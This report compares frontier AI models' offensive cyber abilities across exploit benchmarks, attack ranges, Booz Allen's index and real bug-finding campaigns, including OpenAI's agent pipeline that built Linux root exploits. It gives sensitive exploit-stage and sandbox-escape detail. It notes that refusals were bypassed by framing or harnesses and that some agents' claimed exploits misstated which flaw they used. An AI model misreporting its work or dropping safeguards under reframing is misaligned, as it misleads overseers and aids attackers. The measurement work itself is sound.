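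An exploit developer usually works up to code execution in stages, and ExploitBench scores each stage separately. The hardest stage to reach lies beyond the V8 heap sandbox, a defence that confines an attacker who has corrupted V8's memory to one region of it. (This is a different barrier from the browser sandbox, which an attacker would have to escape afterwards.) The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached a stage in at least one of three runs:

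| Stage | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the flawed lines of code | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 |
| Trigger the flaw | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 |
| Gain some control of memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 |
| Get information or control beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Arbitrary code execution | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models' results are close at the top of the table but far apart at the bottom. Mythos Preview would have been moderately ahead if the benchmark had stopped at the crash. Chance is no longer a plausible explanation when the difference is 18 successes to none.

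The scoring is also hard to cheat. For example, an exploit is credited with reading memory only if it returns a random number that the grading program has just hidden there, and it must succeed in three rounds with the memory arranged differently each time.

Mythos Preview cost an average of $204 per run and GPT-5.5 cost $51, so GPT-5.5 could have had four times as many attempts for the same money. The extra attempts probably wouldn't have closed the gap. GPT-5.5 didn't execute code in any of its 123 runs, which suggests a success rate of at most about 2.4% per run. Even at that rate, it would be expected to exploit only about ten of the 41 flaws if it had twelve runs at each flaw instead of three.

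The harness mattered much more for the order of the other models. At the third stage, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.5 by 16 flaws to 13. When Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders, such as a prompt to submit unfinished work, GPT-5.5 rose to 22 and Gemini fell to 8, partly because more of Gemini's runs ended in technical failures. Mythos Preview led in both harnesses, though its code executions fell from 18 to 16 with the reminders. GPT-5.5 did execute code on one flaw when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own harness for programming.

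ExploitBench covers only one program, V8, and skill with it may not carry over to other targets. Outsiders also can't check the most important result, Mythos Preview's, as easily as the rest. The researchers published the full transcripts for the public models, but they tested Mythos Preview under an agreement with Anthropic and did not publish its transcripts.

### ExploitGym and the effect of defences

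*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) used a larger and more varied set of 898 vulnerabilities, of which 520 were in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each one, a model gets an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into an exploit that runs unauthorised code. Academic researchers designed the test. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were co-authors, and their companies gave access to models and helped with some of the runs.

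With the standard defences off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 120, and GPT-5.4 exploited 54. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 15 and Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited 12. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had 91 flaws in common. Mythos Preview exploited 66 that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 exploited 29 that Mythos Preview did not. If the two models were equally good, those 95 flaws would split this unevenly less than once in a thousand times.

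Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 on this test, but the size of the lead depends on which successes count. A model scores only if it exploits the flaw it was given, and models often got in through a different one. If those cases count too, the two models are nearly level, with 226 successes for Mythos Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5.

The researchers then switched the defences on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved:

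| Target | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The defences stopped most exploits by either model, but they stopped a larger share of GPT-5.5's. The ratio of Mythos Preview's exploits to GPT-5.5's therefore grew from about 1.3 to more than 2. In V8 it grew to nearly 6, which fits the ExploitBench result well. I think the right-hand column for each model is more useful, because real attackers face these defences.

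GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel, however, exploiting 22 flaws to Mythos Preview's 12, and it stayed ahead with the defences on. Wang and colleagues consider the kernel the hardest of the three targets, because many programs share its memory at once and a failed attempt gives little information about what went wrong. In May, Anthropic therefore led in most exploit development, but not in kernel exploits.

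The two models did not work under quite the same conditions. Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions that the others lacked. Its results also came through a collaboration with Anthropic, and only a Claude model judged whether its exploits used the intended flaw, while both a Claude and a GPT model judged GPT-5.5's. In a check against human experts, the Claude judge wrongly accepted 2 of 28 exploits that relied on some other flaw. At that rate, it would have added about five successes to Mythos Preview's total, far fewer than its lead of 37. The extra instructions are harder to rule out as an explanation for the lead, because nobody has published a Mythos Preview run without them.

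The time limit probably reduced the number of tasks Mythos Preview solved. When given six hours per task, it was still solving new ones well after the second hour, whereas Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes. The researchers did not test GPT-5.5 with the longer limit, so it might also have solved more tasks with extra time.

The companies' safety filters were off in all these runs. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in any task, and in 88% of cases the filters blocked it before it had used any tools.

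### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

In June, Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, including ExploitBench, ExploitGym and UK AISI's tasks and ranges, into one index called the Cyber-ECI. It adapts the method behind Epoch's general capabilities index, which gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each test *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and finds the values that best fit

expected score of *m* on *b* = σ(*α*_b (*C*_m − *D*_b)),

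where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The models don't all have to take the same tests, provided that enough tests overlap to link them. The curve is almost flat near the top, so a saturated test has little influence on the estimate.

Epoch then drew a straight line through the best scores since early 2025. To calculate how many months ahead of trend a new model was, it divided the model's points above the line by the line's monthly rise. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

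These figures imply that Mythos Preview was about four months of normal progress ahead of GPT-5.5. The intervals are wide, so the gap could well have been two months or eight. The figures apply to the version that Glasswing participants received, not to the earlier checkpoint, which was about level with GPT-5.5.

Saturated tests had also hidden the difference in April, since Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on Cybench and CyberGym. Most of its jump on the index comes from four less saturated sources: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, UK AISI's ranges and Anthropic's own smart contract test, SCONE-Bench. SCONE-Bench is the weakest source of the four because Anthropic had not published a score for Mythos Preview in the usual form, and Epoch inferred 100% from a remark that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested.

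Epoch also treated 65% as a perfect score on ExploitGym, because a flaw can't be exploited unless it allows code execution, and the benchmark's creators told Epoch that 60 to 70% of the flaws probably do. Epoch found that any maximum of 50% or more gave much the same result. The index left out Mythos Preview's result on Cooling Tower because UK AISI had published only the number of completed runs, not the average number of steps. If anything, leaving it out understates the model's capabilities.

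A four-month lead for Anthropic in April would have disappeared by about August if OpenAI had kept to the trend, but it disappeared somewhat earlier. By early July, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts in OpenAI's own test. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts in UK AISI's test. Sol also did better than Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, though OpenAI used a different harness.

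Anthropic had released Mythos 5 by then, and its system card described the model as only modestly better than Mythos Preview on cyber tests. GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of Mythos 5 too on The Last Ones, so OpenAI led on that range by July, though not necessarily in longer or harder attacks.

### From Mythos 5 to GPT-6 Astra

CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of complete attacks, has scores from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. A model has to plan an operation, recover from its own failures and reach the final goal. Partial success earns no credit, and the score is the average success rate over single runs.

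Anthropic led on this test in June, with Mythos 5 scoring 36.7% and Mythos Preview 29.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 27%, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 59% in September. Irregular found that Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, including one that no earlier OpenAI model had solved.

Astra leads Mythos 5 by 22 points, about what a model would gain by solving two more scenarios on every attempt. With so few scenarios, a model that happens to suit two or three of them can score much higher. Astra was also twelve weeks newer, so part of its lead could be ordinary progress over the summer. But the score more than doubled between Sol and Astra, and a rise that large is unlikely to come only from scenarios that happened to suit Astra.

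When Epoch AI asked in June, Irregular confirmed that the scores from different developers were comparable. Astra's score came later, so that confirmation doesn't cover it. Epoch counts the 13 complete attacks that Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed as a version of this benchmark, but Irregular gave Astra ten scenarios, so the sets may not match exactly.

The table brings together the scores on the three benchmarks, by the month in which they were reported:

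| Test | Month | Developer | Model | Score | Whose figure, and what differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (code execution) | May 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos Preview | 18 of 41 | Lee and Brumley; best of three runs |
| | May 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0 of 41 | Same; 1 of 41 in Codex CLI |
| | May 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 41 | Same |
| | September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 100% | OpenAI's own |
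| ExploitGym | May 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos Preview | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues, with Anthropic; extra instructions |
| | May 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | Wang and colleagues |
| | May 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| | July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9% | OpenAI's own; 869 tasks, different harness |
| | July 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.6% | Meta's own; 869 tasks |
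| | November 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | OpenAI's own |
| CyScenarioBench | November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | Google's report; 13 attacks |
| | April 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark | 0% | Meta's report |
| | June 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos Preview | 29.2% | Anthropic's report |
| | June 2026 | Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 36.7% | Anthropic's report |
| | September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | Irregular, with OpenAI |
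| | September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 59% | Irregular, with OpenAI |

The newest Mythos model in the table is Mythos 5, from June. The later OpenAI scores therefore show how far OpenAI has surpassed the spring Mythos models, but not whether it is ahead of Mythos 5.1 or 5.2.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which means it achieved arbitrary code execution on every flaw in the set. The score may overstate its ability, because Astra may have learned about these flaws in training, as OpenAI acknowledged. This problem grows with time for every benchmark built on published flaws. The training data of a model trained in the summer of 2026 could include discussions of flaws that were still obscure a year earlier.

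ExploitGym scores have more room to rise, though less than the percentages suggest. If only about 65% of its flaws allow code execution, GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% is already about three quarters of the highest possible score.

### Booz Allen's index

Anthropic's newer models appear in a ranking by Booz Allen Hamilton, which works largely for the US government. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier*, published on 2 September 2026, introduced a Cyber Weapon Index and applied it to 18 American and Chinese models. The index is the average of two scores out of 100.

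The first score is for finding vulnerabilities in compiled programs without their source code. Booz Allen used two targets, a small program with a planted flaw and a large software library with a real, unpublished flaw. The second score measures how far a model gets in attacking a Windows network, from reconnaissance to control of the whole domain. Booz Allen tested each model both with and without a stolen employee login. It repeated each test but doesn't give the number of runs. It scored the attacks from the network's logs, not from the models' reports of what they had done.

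| Model | Finding flaws | Attacking the network | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | 36 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 23 | 45 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 |

Mythos took control of the network in every attempt when it had a login, and it was the only model to take control without one. The table lists it only as "Claude Mythos", but the text identifies the model that exploited the real flaw as Mythos 5. Three others, Grok-4.5, Muse Spark 1.1 and GLM-5.2, gained full control when they had a login. Grok-4.5 came second, in one of the few tests that xAI's models have shared with other developers' models. The result suggests that xAI was not far behind OpenAI's general-purpose model of the summer.

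Other parts of the ranking are hard to reconcile with the tests above. Muse Spark 1.1 did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking the network, although Sol had solved 43 times as many ExploitGym tasks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that had reached only step 11 of The Last Ones on average in UK AISI's tests, ranked above GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Refusals probably explain some of this. When Booz Allen asked for a stealthy attack, OpenAI's general model refused, but its cyber-tuned model carried out the same task. A model that refuses gets no points for skill it may have, so the index reflects both what models can do and what they refuse to do. That is relevant to someone worried about misuse of the public versions, but it makes the index a poor guide to which company has the most capable model.

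The score for finding flaws rests on even less evidence. Nearly every model did well on the planted flaw, so most of the difference at the top comes from a single real flaw. The report says that all nine frontier models tested through their developers' APIs scored zero on the real flaw, but then says that Anthropic's frontier models identified it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* pointed out this contradiction and suggested that the zero may refer to the scoring and not to every attempt.

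### How much does the harness matter?

Booz Allen first tested the models with no harness beyond a way to issue commands one at a time. It then paired Claude Sonnet with an attack harness and reported that the pair "rivaled Claude Mythos' performance". The Next Web reports that the version used was Sonnet 5, which had scored 13 on its own. If so, the harness made up a 67-point difference from Mythos.

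If this were generally true, comparisons between developers would matter little, because any attacker with good software could make a mediocre model as capable as Mythos. The ExploitBench results are strong evidence against such a broad claim. Changing the harness gave GPT-5.5 code execution on one flaw, while Mythos Preview achieved it on 18.

The two findings may be compatible, because they concern different skills. An attack on a network consists of many fairly simple steps, and a model that can do each step may still fail because it loses track of its plan. A harness that keeps track of the plan and the stolen passwords solves this problem, but it can't supply the reasoning needed to get past V8's sandbox. I therefore expect harnesses to narrow the gap between developers much more on ranges than on exploit benchmarks.

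The harness may also have made Sonnet more willing to carry out attacks. Booz Allen noted that a model that refuses an attack in one setting may carry it out in another with cyber-specific tools and different framing, so part of the 67 points could come from fewer refusals. Booz Allen published no score for the combination and no results for a second model with the same harness, so readers can't tell how much of the gain came from greater skill.

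The index should also be read with caution because Booz Allen benefits commercially when the threat looks urgent and widespread. On the day it published the index, the company launched Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against autonomous AI attackers. The report recommends mandatory readiness standards and a national testing programme, both of which could bring work to firms like Booz Allen. This commercial interest doesn't make the measurements wrong.

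### Changes to the index after September

The first edition did not include GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released the day after publication. On 9 September, Booz Allen reissued the report with an addendum on newly released models, which replaces the original rankings where noted. The table above therefore shows rankings from early September, not current ones.

On 28 October, Booz Allen extended the index to 30 models and now ranked Claude Opus 5 first. Claude Opus 5 gained full control of the network in every attempt, with and without a login, and set a new record for finding flaws in real software. GPT-6.1 Sol entered in fourth place. The highest-ranked Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, came seventh. It scored 70 points for attacking the network, while the best American model scored 86.

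Anthropic led this index in October with a model outside the Mythos family. Refusals cast doubt on that lead, as they did in September, and perhaps more so. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused the attack tasks in setups where Booz Allen lacked special permission from the developer, so the update contains little evidence about how well xAI's or Google's models can take over a network.

In September, Booz Allen predicted that most of the models would be able to carry out a complete attack within six months. Eight weeks later, it found that three of the 30 could. Four months of the forecast period remained, but most of the models were still far from being able to do so.

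### What the common tests leave out

Vulnerability discovery is still the largest gap in the evidence comparing developers, and Booz Allen's single real flaw adds little. ExploitGym provides a little incidental evidence because models sometimes broke in through a flaw other than the one they were given. GPT-5.5 did this 90 times and Mythos Preview 69 times. This weakly suggests that GPT-5.5 was at least as good at noticing other ways in, but some of those flaws were probably already public, and a model that exploits the intended flaw has no reason to look for another.

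The comparisons are also little guide to how the models perform against active defenders. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have none. Booz Allen's network was defended and had intrusion-detection sensors, but the report describes the sensors as a way to verify the scores and doesn't describe a security team trying to remove the models. Booz Allen claims that active countermeasures, such as planting false information for the attacking model to find, reduced attackers' success by more than 95% in its own tests. The Next Web noted that nobody had independently verified that figure. If it is even roughly right, the models may rank differently on an actively defended network than on an undefended one.

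The comparisons also don't measure how much a model helps a human attacker, because in all of them the model works alone. A model that gets stuck after step 20 of an attack may still be very useful to someone who can do step 21 herself, and two models with quite different scores could help her about equally.

The newest models are the hardest to compare. The published results on Zero Energy and FrontierCyber cover only OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's main evidence for Mythos 5.2 is its own rediscovery test. A model could be very good at attacking systems but poor at rediscovering flaws, or the reverse, so these results don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic was ahead in December.

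## Does bug-finding in real software show a gap?

If Anthropic's models are better at finding vulnerabilities, the difference should be visible in the software people use. Companies with early access to Claude Mythos Preview began disclosing far more flaws in the spring of 2026. But OpenAI's models have also found hundreds of serious flaws, and the two developers searched different code, spent different sums and had different amounts of human help. The counts are therefore poor evidence of which developer is ahead, though they are good evidence that both developers' models can find flaws in large numbers.

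### More flaws, but also more money

Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities usually get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, so anyone can count how many a company discloses. Epoch AI counted those rated high or critical at 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch expected further growth because flaws take a while to reach the public record.

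The timing fits both the arrival of Mythos Preview and the jump in spending that Epoch noted. Companies may just have searched harder, helped by Anthropic's usage credits and OpenAI's Daybreak programme. Disclosures also rose well beyond Anthropic's partners. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* cites figures published in October by Google's threat intelligence group, which show that monthly disclosures had more than doubled since the start of the year.

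Disclosures also lag far behind discoveries, because people have to check and repair each flaw. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives Anthropic's figures for 281 open-source projects up to 22 May. Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 1,726 to be real, and the projects had adopted 97 fixes. The total for the same search therefore depends on whether one counts candidates, confirmed flaws or fixes. The 91% confirmation rate is high, but the firms reviewed only 8% of the candidates. If they began with the most promising ones, a smaller share of the rest would turn out to be real.

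### Firms with access and firms without

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, tried to separate the effect of access from the general rise. He compared 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models, from six months before the launch to six months after. The 13 are the launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May.

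Chinese firms are smaller and work under stricter disclosure rules, so Mosk doesn't assume that they would disclose as many flaws as the Glasswing firms. He assumes only that, without Glasswing, disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same rate. In simplified form, his equation is

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + *β* × access,

where *N* is the number of vulnerabilities a firm discloses in a month. The firm effect absorbs lasting differences between firms, and the month effect absorbs anything that affects all of them at once. What remains, *β*, is the gain from access.

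Mosk estimates *β* at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.19, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms'. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more, to about two and a half times the earlier level, so the extra disclosures weren't mostly trivial. When Mosk tested a false launch date one year earlier, he found no effect.

The first method adds 1 to each count before taking the logarithm. This hides much of any growth when counts are small, and the average Chinese firm disclosed only 0.6 flaws a month before the launch. A second method, which uses the counts directly, gives an even larger gain, roughly a tripling.

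The gain is much smaller, about 40% (*β* = 0.339), when Mosk compares the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China. The standard error implies a 95% interval from a 5% fall to a 107% rise, although a test better suited to so few firms finds the effect significant.

The drop is partly due to the shorter period. This comparison has to stop in May because Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access in June, and some of the 26 may have been among them. It therefore covers only the first two months of access, when the gain over the Chinese firms was also small (0.24 and 0.52, compared with up to 1.06 later). Those monthly figures use a different baseline, so the match is rough, but it suggests that the choice of comparison firms explains less of the drop than the two headline estimates imply.

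The non-Chinese firms could also use GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's public models, while the Chinese firms relied on weaker domestic ones. Some non-Chinese firms may even have had Mythos Preview from the start, since Anthropic never named the 40 or so other organisations that got access at launch. The 40% is more relevant than the 120% for comparing developers, because it is closer to what Mythos Preview added for companies that could already buy good American models.

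Even that figure doesn't isolate Mythos Preview's effect. Flaws that the Glasswing firms' own security teams demonstrably found rose from about 4 to 32 per firm per month, which is the best evidence in the study that the model made a difference. But these flaws account for only about a third of the total increase. Reports from outside researchers, who had no access to the model, roughly tripled, and most of that rise came from people who weren't credited with any flaws in 2024. Publicly available AI models may well have made these newcomers productive.

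The firms with access also used rival models. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), Palo Alto Networks used Mythos, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. About 30% of the models' findings were false alarms, though the share fell as the company gave the models more information about its systems. Google, another of the 13 firms, has its own bug-finding system, Big Sleep.

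### Small models and Anthropic's showcase flaws

Some sceptics argued that much cheaper models could have found the same flaws. The best-known evidence comes from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the company's founder, Fort, gave eight small or inexpensive models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted a memory overflow in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder because it depends on a counter growing too large and wrapping around. One model worked it out completely, and another declared the code secure.

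However, the models had an easier task than Mythos Preview. Fort gave them the faulty function and explained its context, such as which value came from the network, so they didn't have to search a whole operating system for it. They also only had to describe an exploit, not build a working one. Fort says this openly, but many people who cited his results didn't mention it.

Fort later gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function as well, three times each. Only one recognised every time that the flaw was gone, and three called the safe code vulnerable every time. This would be a serious problem in a real search, where almost all the code is safe. If a model catches every flaw but also raises a false alarm on a share *f* of safe functions, and a share *p* of all functions is flawed, then

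share of alarms that are real = *p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If one function in a thousand is flawed and 10% of the safe ones trigger false alarms, a developer would have to read about a hundred reports to find one flaw.

Semgrep, which also makes code-scanning tools, repeated the exercise in *Needles and haystacks*, but gave several models the entire file that contained the flaw instead of the isolated function. None found it. They came closer when they saw only the function, but became reliable only with a precise description of how the flaw worked. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* is more favourable to the sceptics. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an older model also made by Anthropic, succeeded on the OpenBSD flaw in three of three runs, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in none.

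AISLE's work on real projects is stronger evidence than its test of small models. The company reports more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects, including 15 in OpenSSL, the encryption library. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* relies on public credits for findings like these. AISLE used a mix of models, including Anthropic's, and found that the best one varied by task. Its record suggests that a well-designed system can make up for not having Mythos Preview, but not that a small model can do so by itself.

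### One flaw in curl

The other result that sceptics cite comes from curl, a file-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Anthropic had offered curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, access to Mythos Preview, but he never received it, and someone else ran a scan for him. The report of 6 May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug. He saw no evidence that Mythos was significantly better than earlier tools and called the excitement about it mainly marketing.

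In the eight to ten months before Mythos Preview was tried on curl, other AI tools, including AISLE's and OpenAI's Codex Security, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. Stenberg acknowledged that the easy flaws were already gone. Epoch AI took the result to mean that earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have.

By late May, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, a record for the project, and at least eleven of them did not come from the Mythos scan. Some may have been in code added after the scan, but the scan probably missed others. A single scan can't show whether the model would have found those on a second attempt.

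Anthropic's newer scanning service found more, reporting 45 vulnerabilities in curl in November. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Although 41 of the 45 reports described a real problem, the confirmation rate was only 11%, compared with the 91% that reviewers found in Anthropic's open-source sample. The curl team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. A different standard can therefore change the count several times over, even if the model finds the same problems.

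### Why three models found different flaws

On 18 November the software security firm Echo published a more direct comparison. Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the same three open-source packages and the same software for searching and checking. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the models flagged 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were flagged by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

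| Model | Findings that passed validation | Time | Cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 25 | 198 minutes | $303 | $12.12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | 174 minutes | $22 | $2.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 | 24 minutes | $30 | $3.75 |

Mythos 5.1 has the highest total but also the highest cost per pass, though Echo's prices reflect its own access terms. The ranking also varies by package. OpenAI's Sol accounted for six of the seven passes on one of the two Java libraries, and would have ranked first if Echo had tested only that library. On the other, GLM-5.3 found six validated issues that both rivals missed.

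The validation was automated, and no maintainer confirmed the results. Echo tested only findings rated High or Critical, so a model that rates its findings more severely gets more chances to pass. The three models' ratings differed widely. GLM-5.3 gave a Critical rating to one flaw in a package with more than 350 million downloads a month. Mythos 5.1 rated the same flaw High, Sol classified the behaviour as intended, and the automated check rated it Low.

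It is tempting to conclude that each model has its own strengths, but each ran only once, and chance alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose that the packages contain 287 issues and that any run, by any model, has a one-in-six chance of flagging each of them. The expected number that exactly *k* of three runs flag is

287 × C(3, *k*) × (1/6)^*k* × (5/6)^(3 − *k*).

This gives about 100 issues found by only one run, 20 by two and 1.3 by all three, which is almost exactly what Echo observed. Three runs of the same model might have disagreed just as much. The calculation is simplified, since the models flagged different numbers of issues and some are probably false, but Echo would need several runs per model to tell lasting differences between the models from chance.

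Models probably differ in some lasting ways. SRLabs, a security research firm, compared Claude with three open-weight models and reported that each found different kinds of flaws. For example, Claude was best at reasoning about a program's overall design, and GLM-5 was best at following data through it.

Under either explanation, a single ranking is misleading, because the top model and the others find mostly different bugs. A company that searches its code only with Mythos 5.1 could miss a flaw that an attacker finds with GLM-5.3, which cost a fourteenth as much in Echo's test. Adding a second, weaker model may help that company more than switching to a slightly better one.

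### OpenAI's Linux search and the Daybreak findings

OpenAI's largest published search covered the Linux kernel, which has more than 40 million lines of code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes how it worked in mid-October:

- One group of AI agents picked out the security-relevant parts that an ordinary user can reach, about 7% of the code.
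- Another group found 2,308 possible flaws there within 12 hours.
- Further agents tried to trigger each flaw on isolated machines and succeeded with 1,724 of them.
- The last group wrote exploits for the most promising flaws, with the usual protections of a desktop Linux system switched on.

The run produced 1,169 working exploits, which used 948 distinct vulnerabilities and give an ordinary user full control of the machine. They help only an attacker who can already run programs on it. The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,280 per vulnerability. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI's researchers found ten techniques that were new to them and to the outside experts they asked.

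OpenAI found that some of its agents' claims were wrong. In an early run, 20 of 200 claimed exploits relied on an unknown flaw other than the one the agent was supposed to use. OpenAI then added an independent check, and its researchers review each exploit and patch before anything goes to the kernel's maintainers.

Those maintainers already knew about many of the flaws. When the ten-day analysis ended, 61 of the 948 had a final patch and 43 a provisional one, while people were reporting and publicly discussing another 299. If these groups don't overlap, about 43% were already known. Other researchers were evidently finding the same flaws at the same time. The remaining 545 or so are a better measure of what the search added, though others may have known about some privately.

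In *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, TechRadar takes the results seriously but thinks the report reads like marketing. TechRadar calls the model only "upcoming", while ITPro identifies it as GPT-6 Cyber. TechRadar compares the model's 948 vulnerabilities with the 24 exploits GPT-5.5-Cyber developed. Without the earlier search's budget, readers can't tell how much of the fortyfold increase came from a better model.

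Those 24 exploits were among the Daybreak results that OpenAI announced in June. The Hacker News (2026) also lists a 23-year-old memory flaw in OpenBSD, where Mythos Preview had found the 27-year-old one. it-daily's *Tracking down security vulnerabilities* adds 34 flaws in FreeBSD and six in dnsmasq, a common network program.

In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Cyber had found at least five flaws in a mobile operating system, three critical ones in a popular database and more than 400 in an operating system kernel. It named none of them. Outsiders can check one other flaw in the announcement, CVE-2026-15903 in Chrome's V8 engine, because Google has fixed it. V8's compiler skipped a check when converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. If a program then used that number as a list index, an attacker could read or overwrite memory past the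 end of the list. GPT-5.6 Cyber also found a second flaw that could be used to get past V8's own sandbox.

Mozilla, which develops Firefox, used Mythos Preview to search the browser's code in the spring and judged it as good as elite security researchers. GPT-6 Cyber later found 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla has since patched. The order was reversed in curl, where Mythos Preview found little after OpenAI's tool had already searched the code. A newer model with a new budget will often find something in code that an older one has searched, so neither case shows which company's models are better.

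### Counts under different conditions

A larger budget can outweigh a real difference in skill. Suppose that in each run, one model has a one-in-six chance of finding each of the 287 issues in the example above, and a better model has a one-in-three chance. With one run each, the better model would find about 96 issues and the weaker one 48. With ten independent runs each, the gap would narrow to 282 against 241, just as extra attempts narrow the gap on benchmarks. But if the weaker model got ten runs and the better one only one, the weaker model would find more, 241 against 96. Such a difference in budget is realistic, since Mythos 5.1 cost ten times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol in Echo's test. In practice, the weaker model will also never find some flaws, however often it runs. A better model matters most for those flaws, and the total number of issues found doesn't show how many of them there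 are.

The choice of target matters as much. A kernel that few AI tools have searched may yield hundreds of flaws, while a small, heavily reviewed program like curl may yield one. The amount of human help also varies. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a Daybreak project with the security firm Trail of Bits, engineers review findings before maintainers see them. A maintainer who receives only reviewed reports will think the model more accurate than one who, like Stenberg, gets its raw output.

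Counts are still useful as lower limits. The 948 Linux flaws show that an OpenAI model could find and exploit serious flaws in large numbers by October, regardless of what Anthropic's models might have found there. Six months earlier, only Anthropic had claimed anything on that scale. Mosk's study gives good reason to think Mythos Preview helped the companies that had it, but its advantage over OpenAI's models of the time could have been large or quite small. To measure that advantage, someone would have to give the models the same unsearched code and budget, run each several times, and have the same people check the results without knowing which model produced them.

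## What do the developers publish about cyber capability?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all publish documents about the cyber capabilities of their main models, usually at release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta now report scores on some of the same tests, so readers can make rough comparisons. The companies' risk ratings are much harder to compare. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra at its highest cyber level, and Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 has not reached the company's "Tier 2", but the two levels describe different abilities, so the ratings don't show which model is the better attacker.

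### The documents side by side

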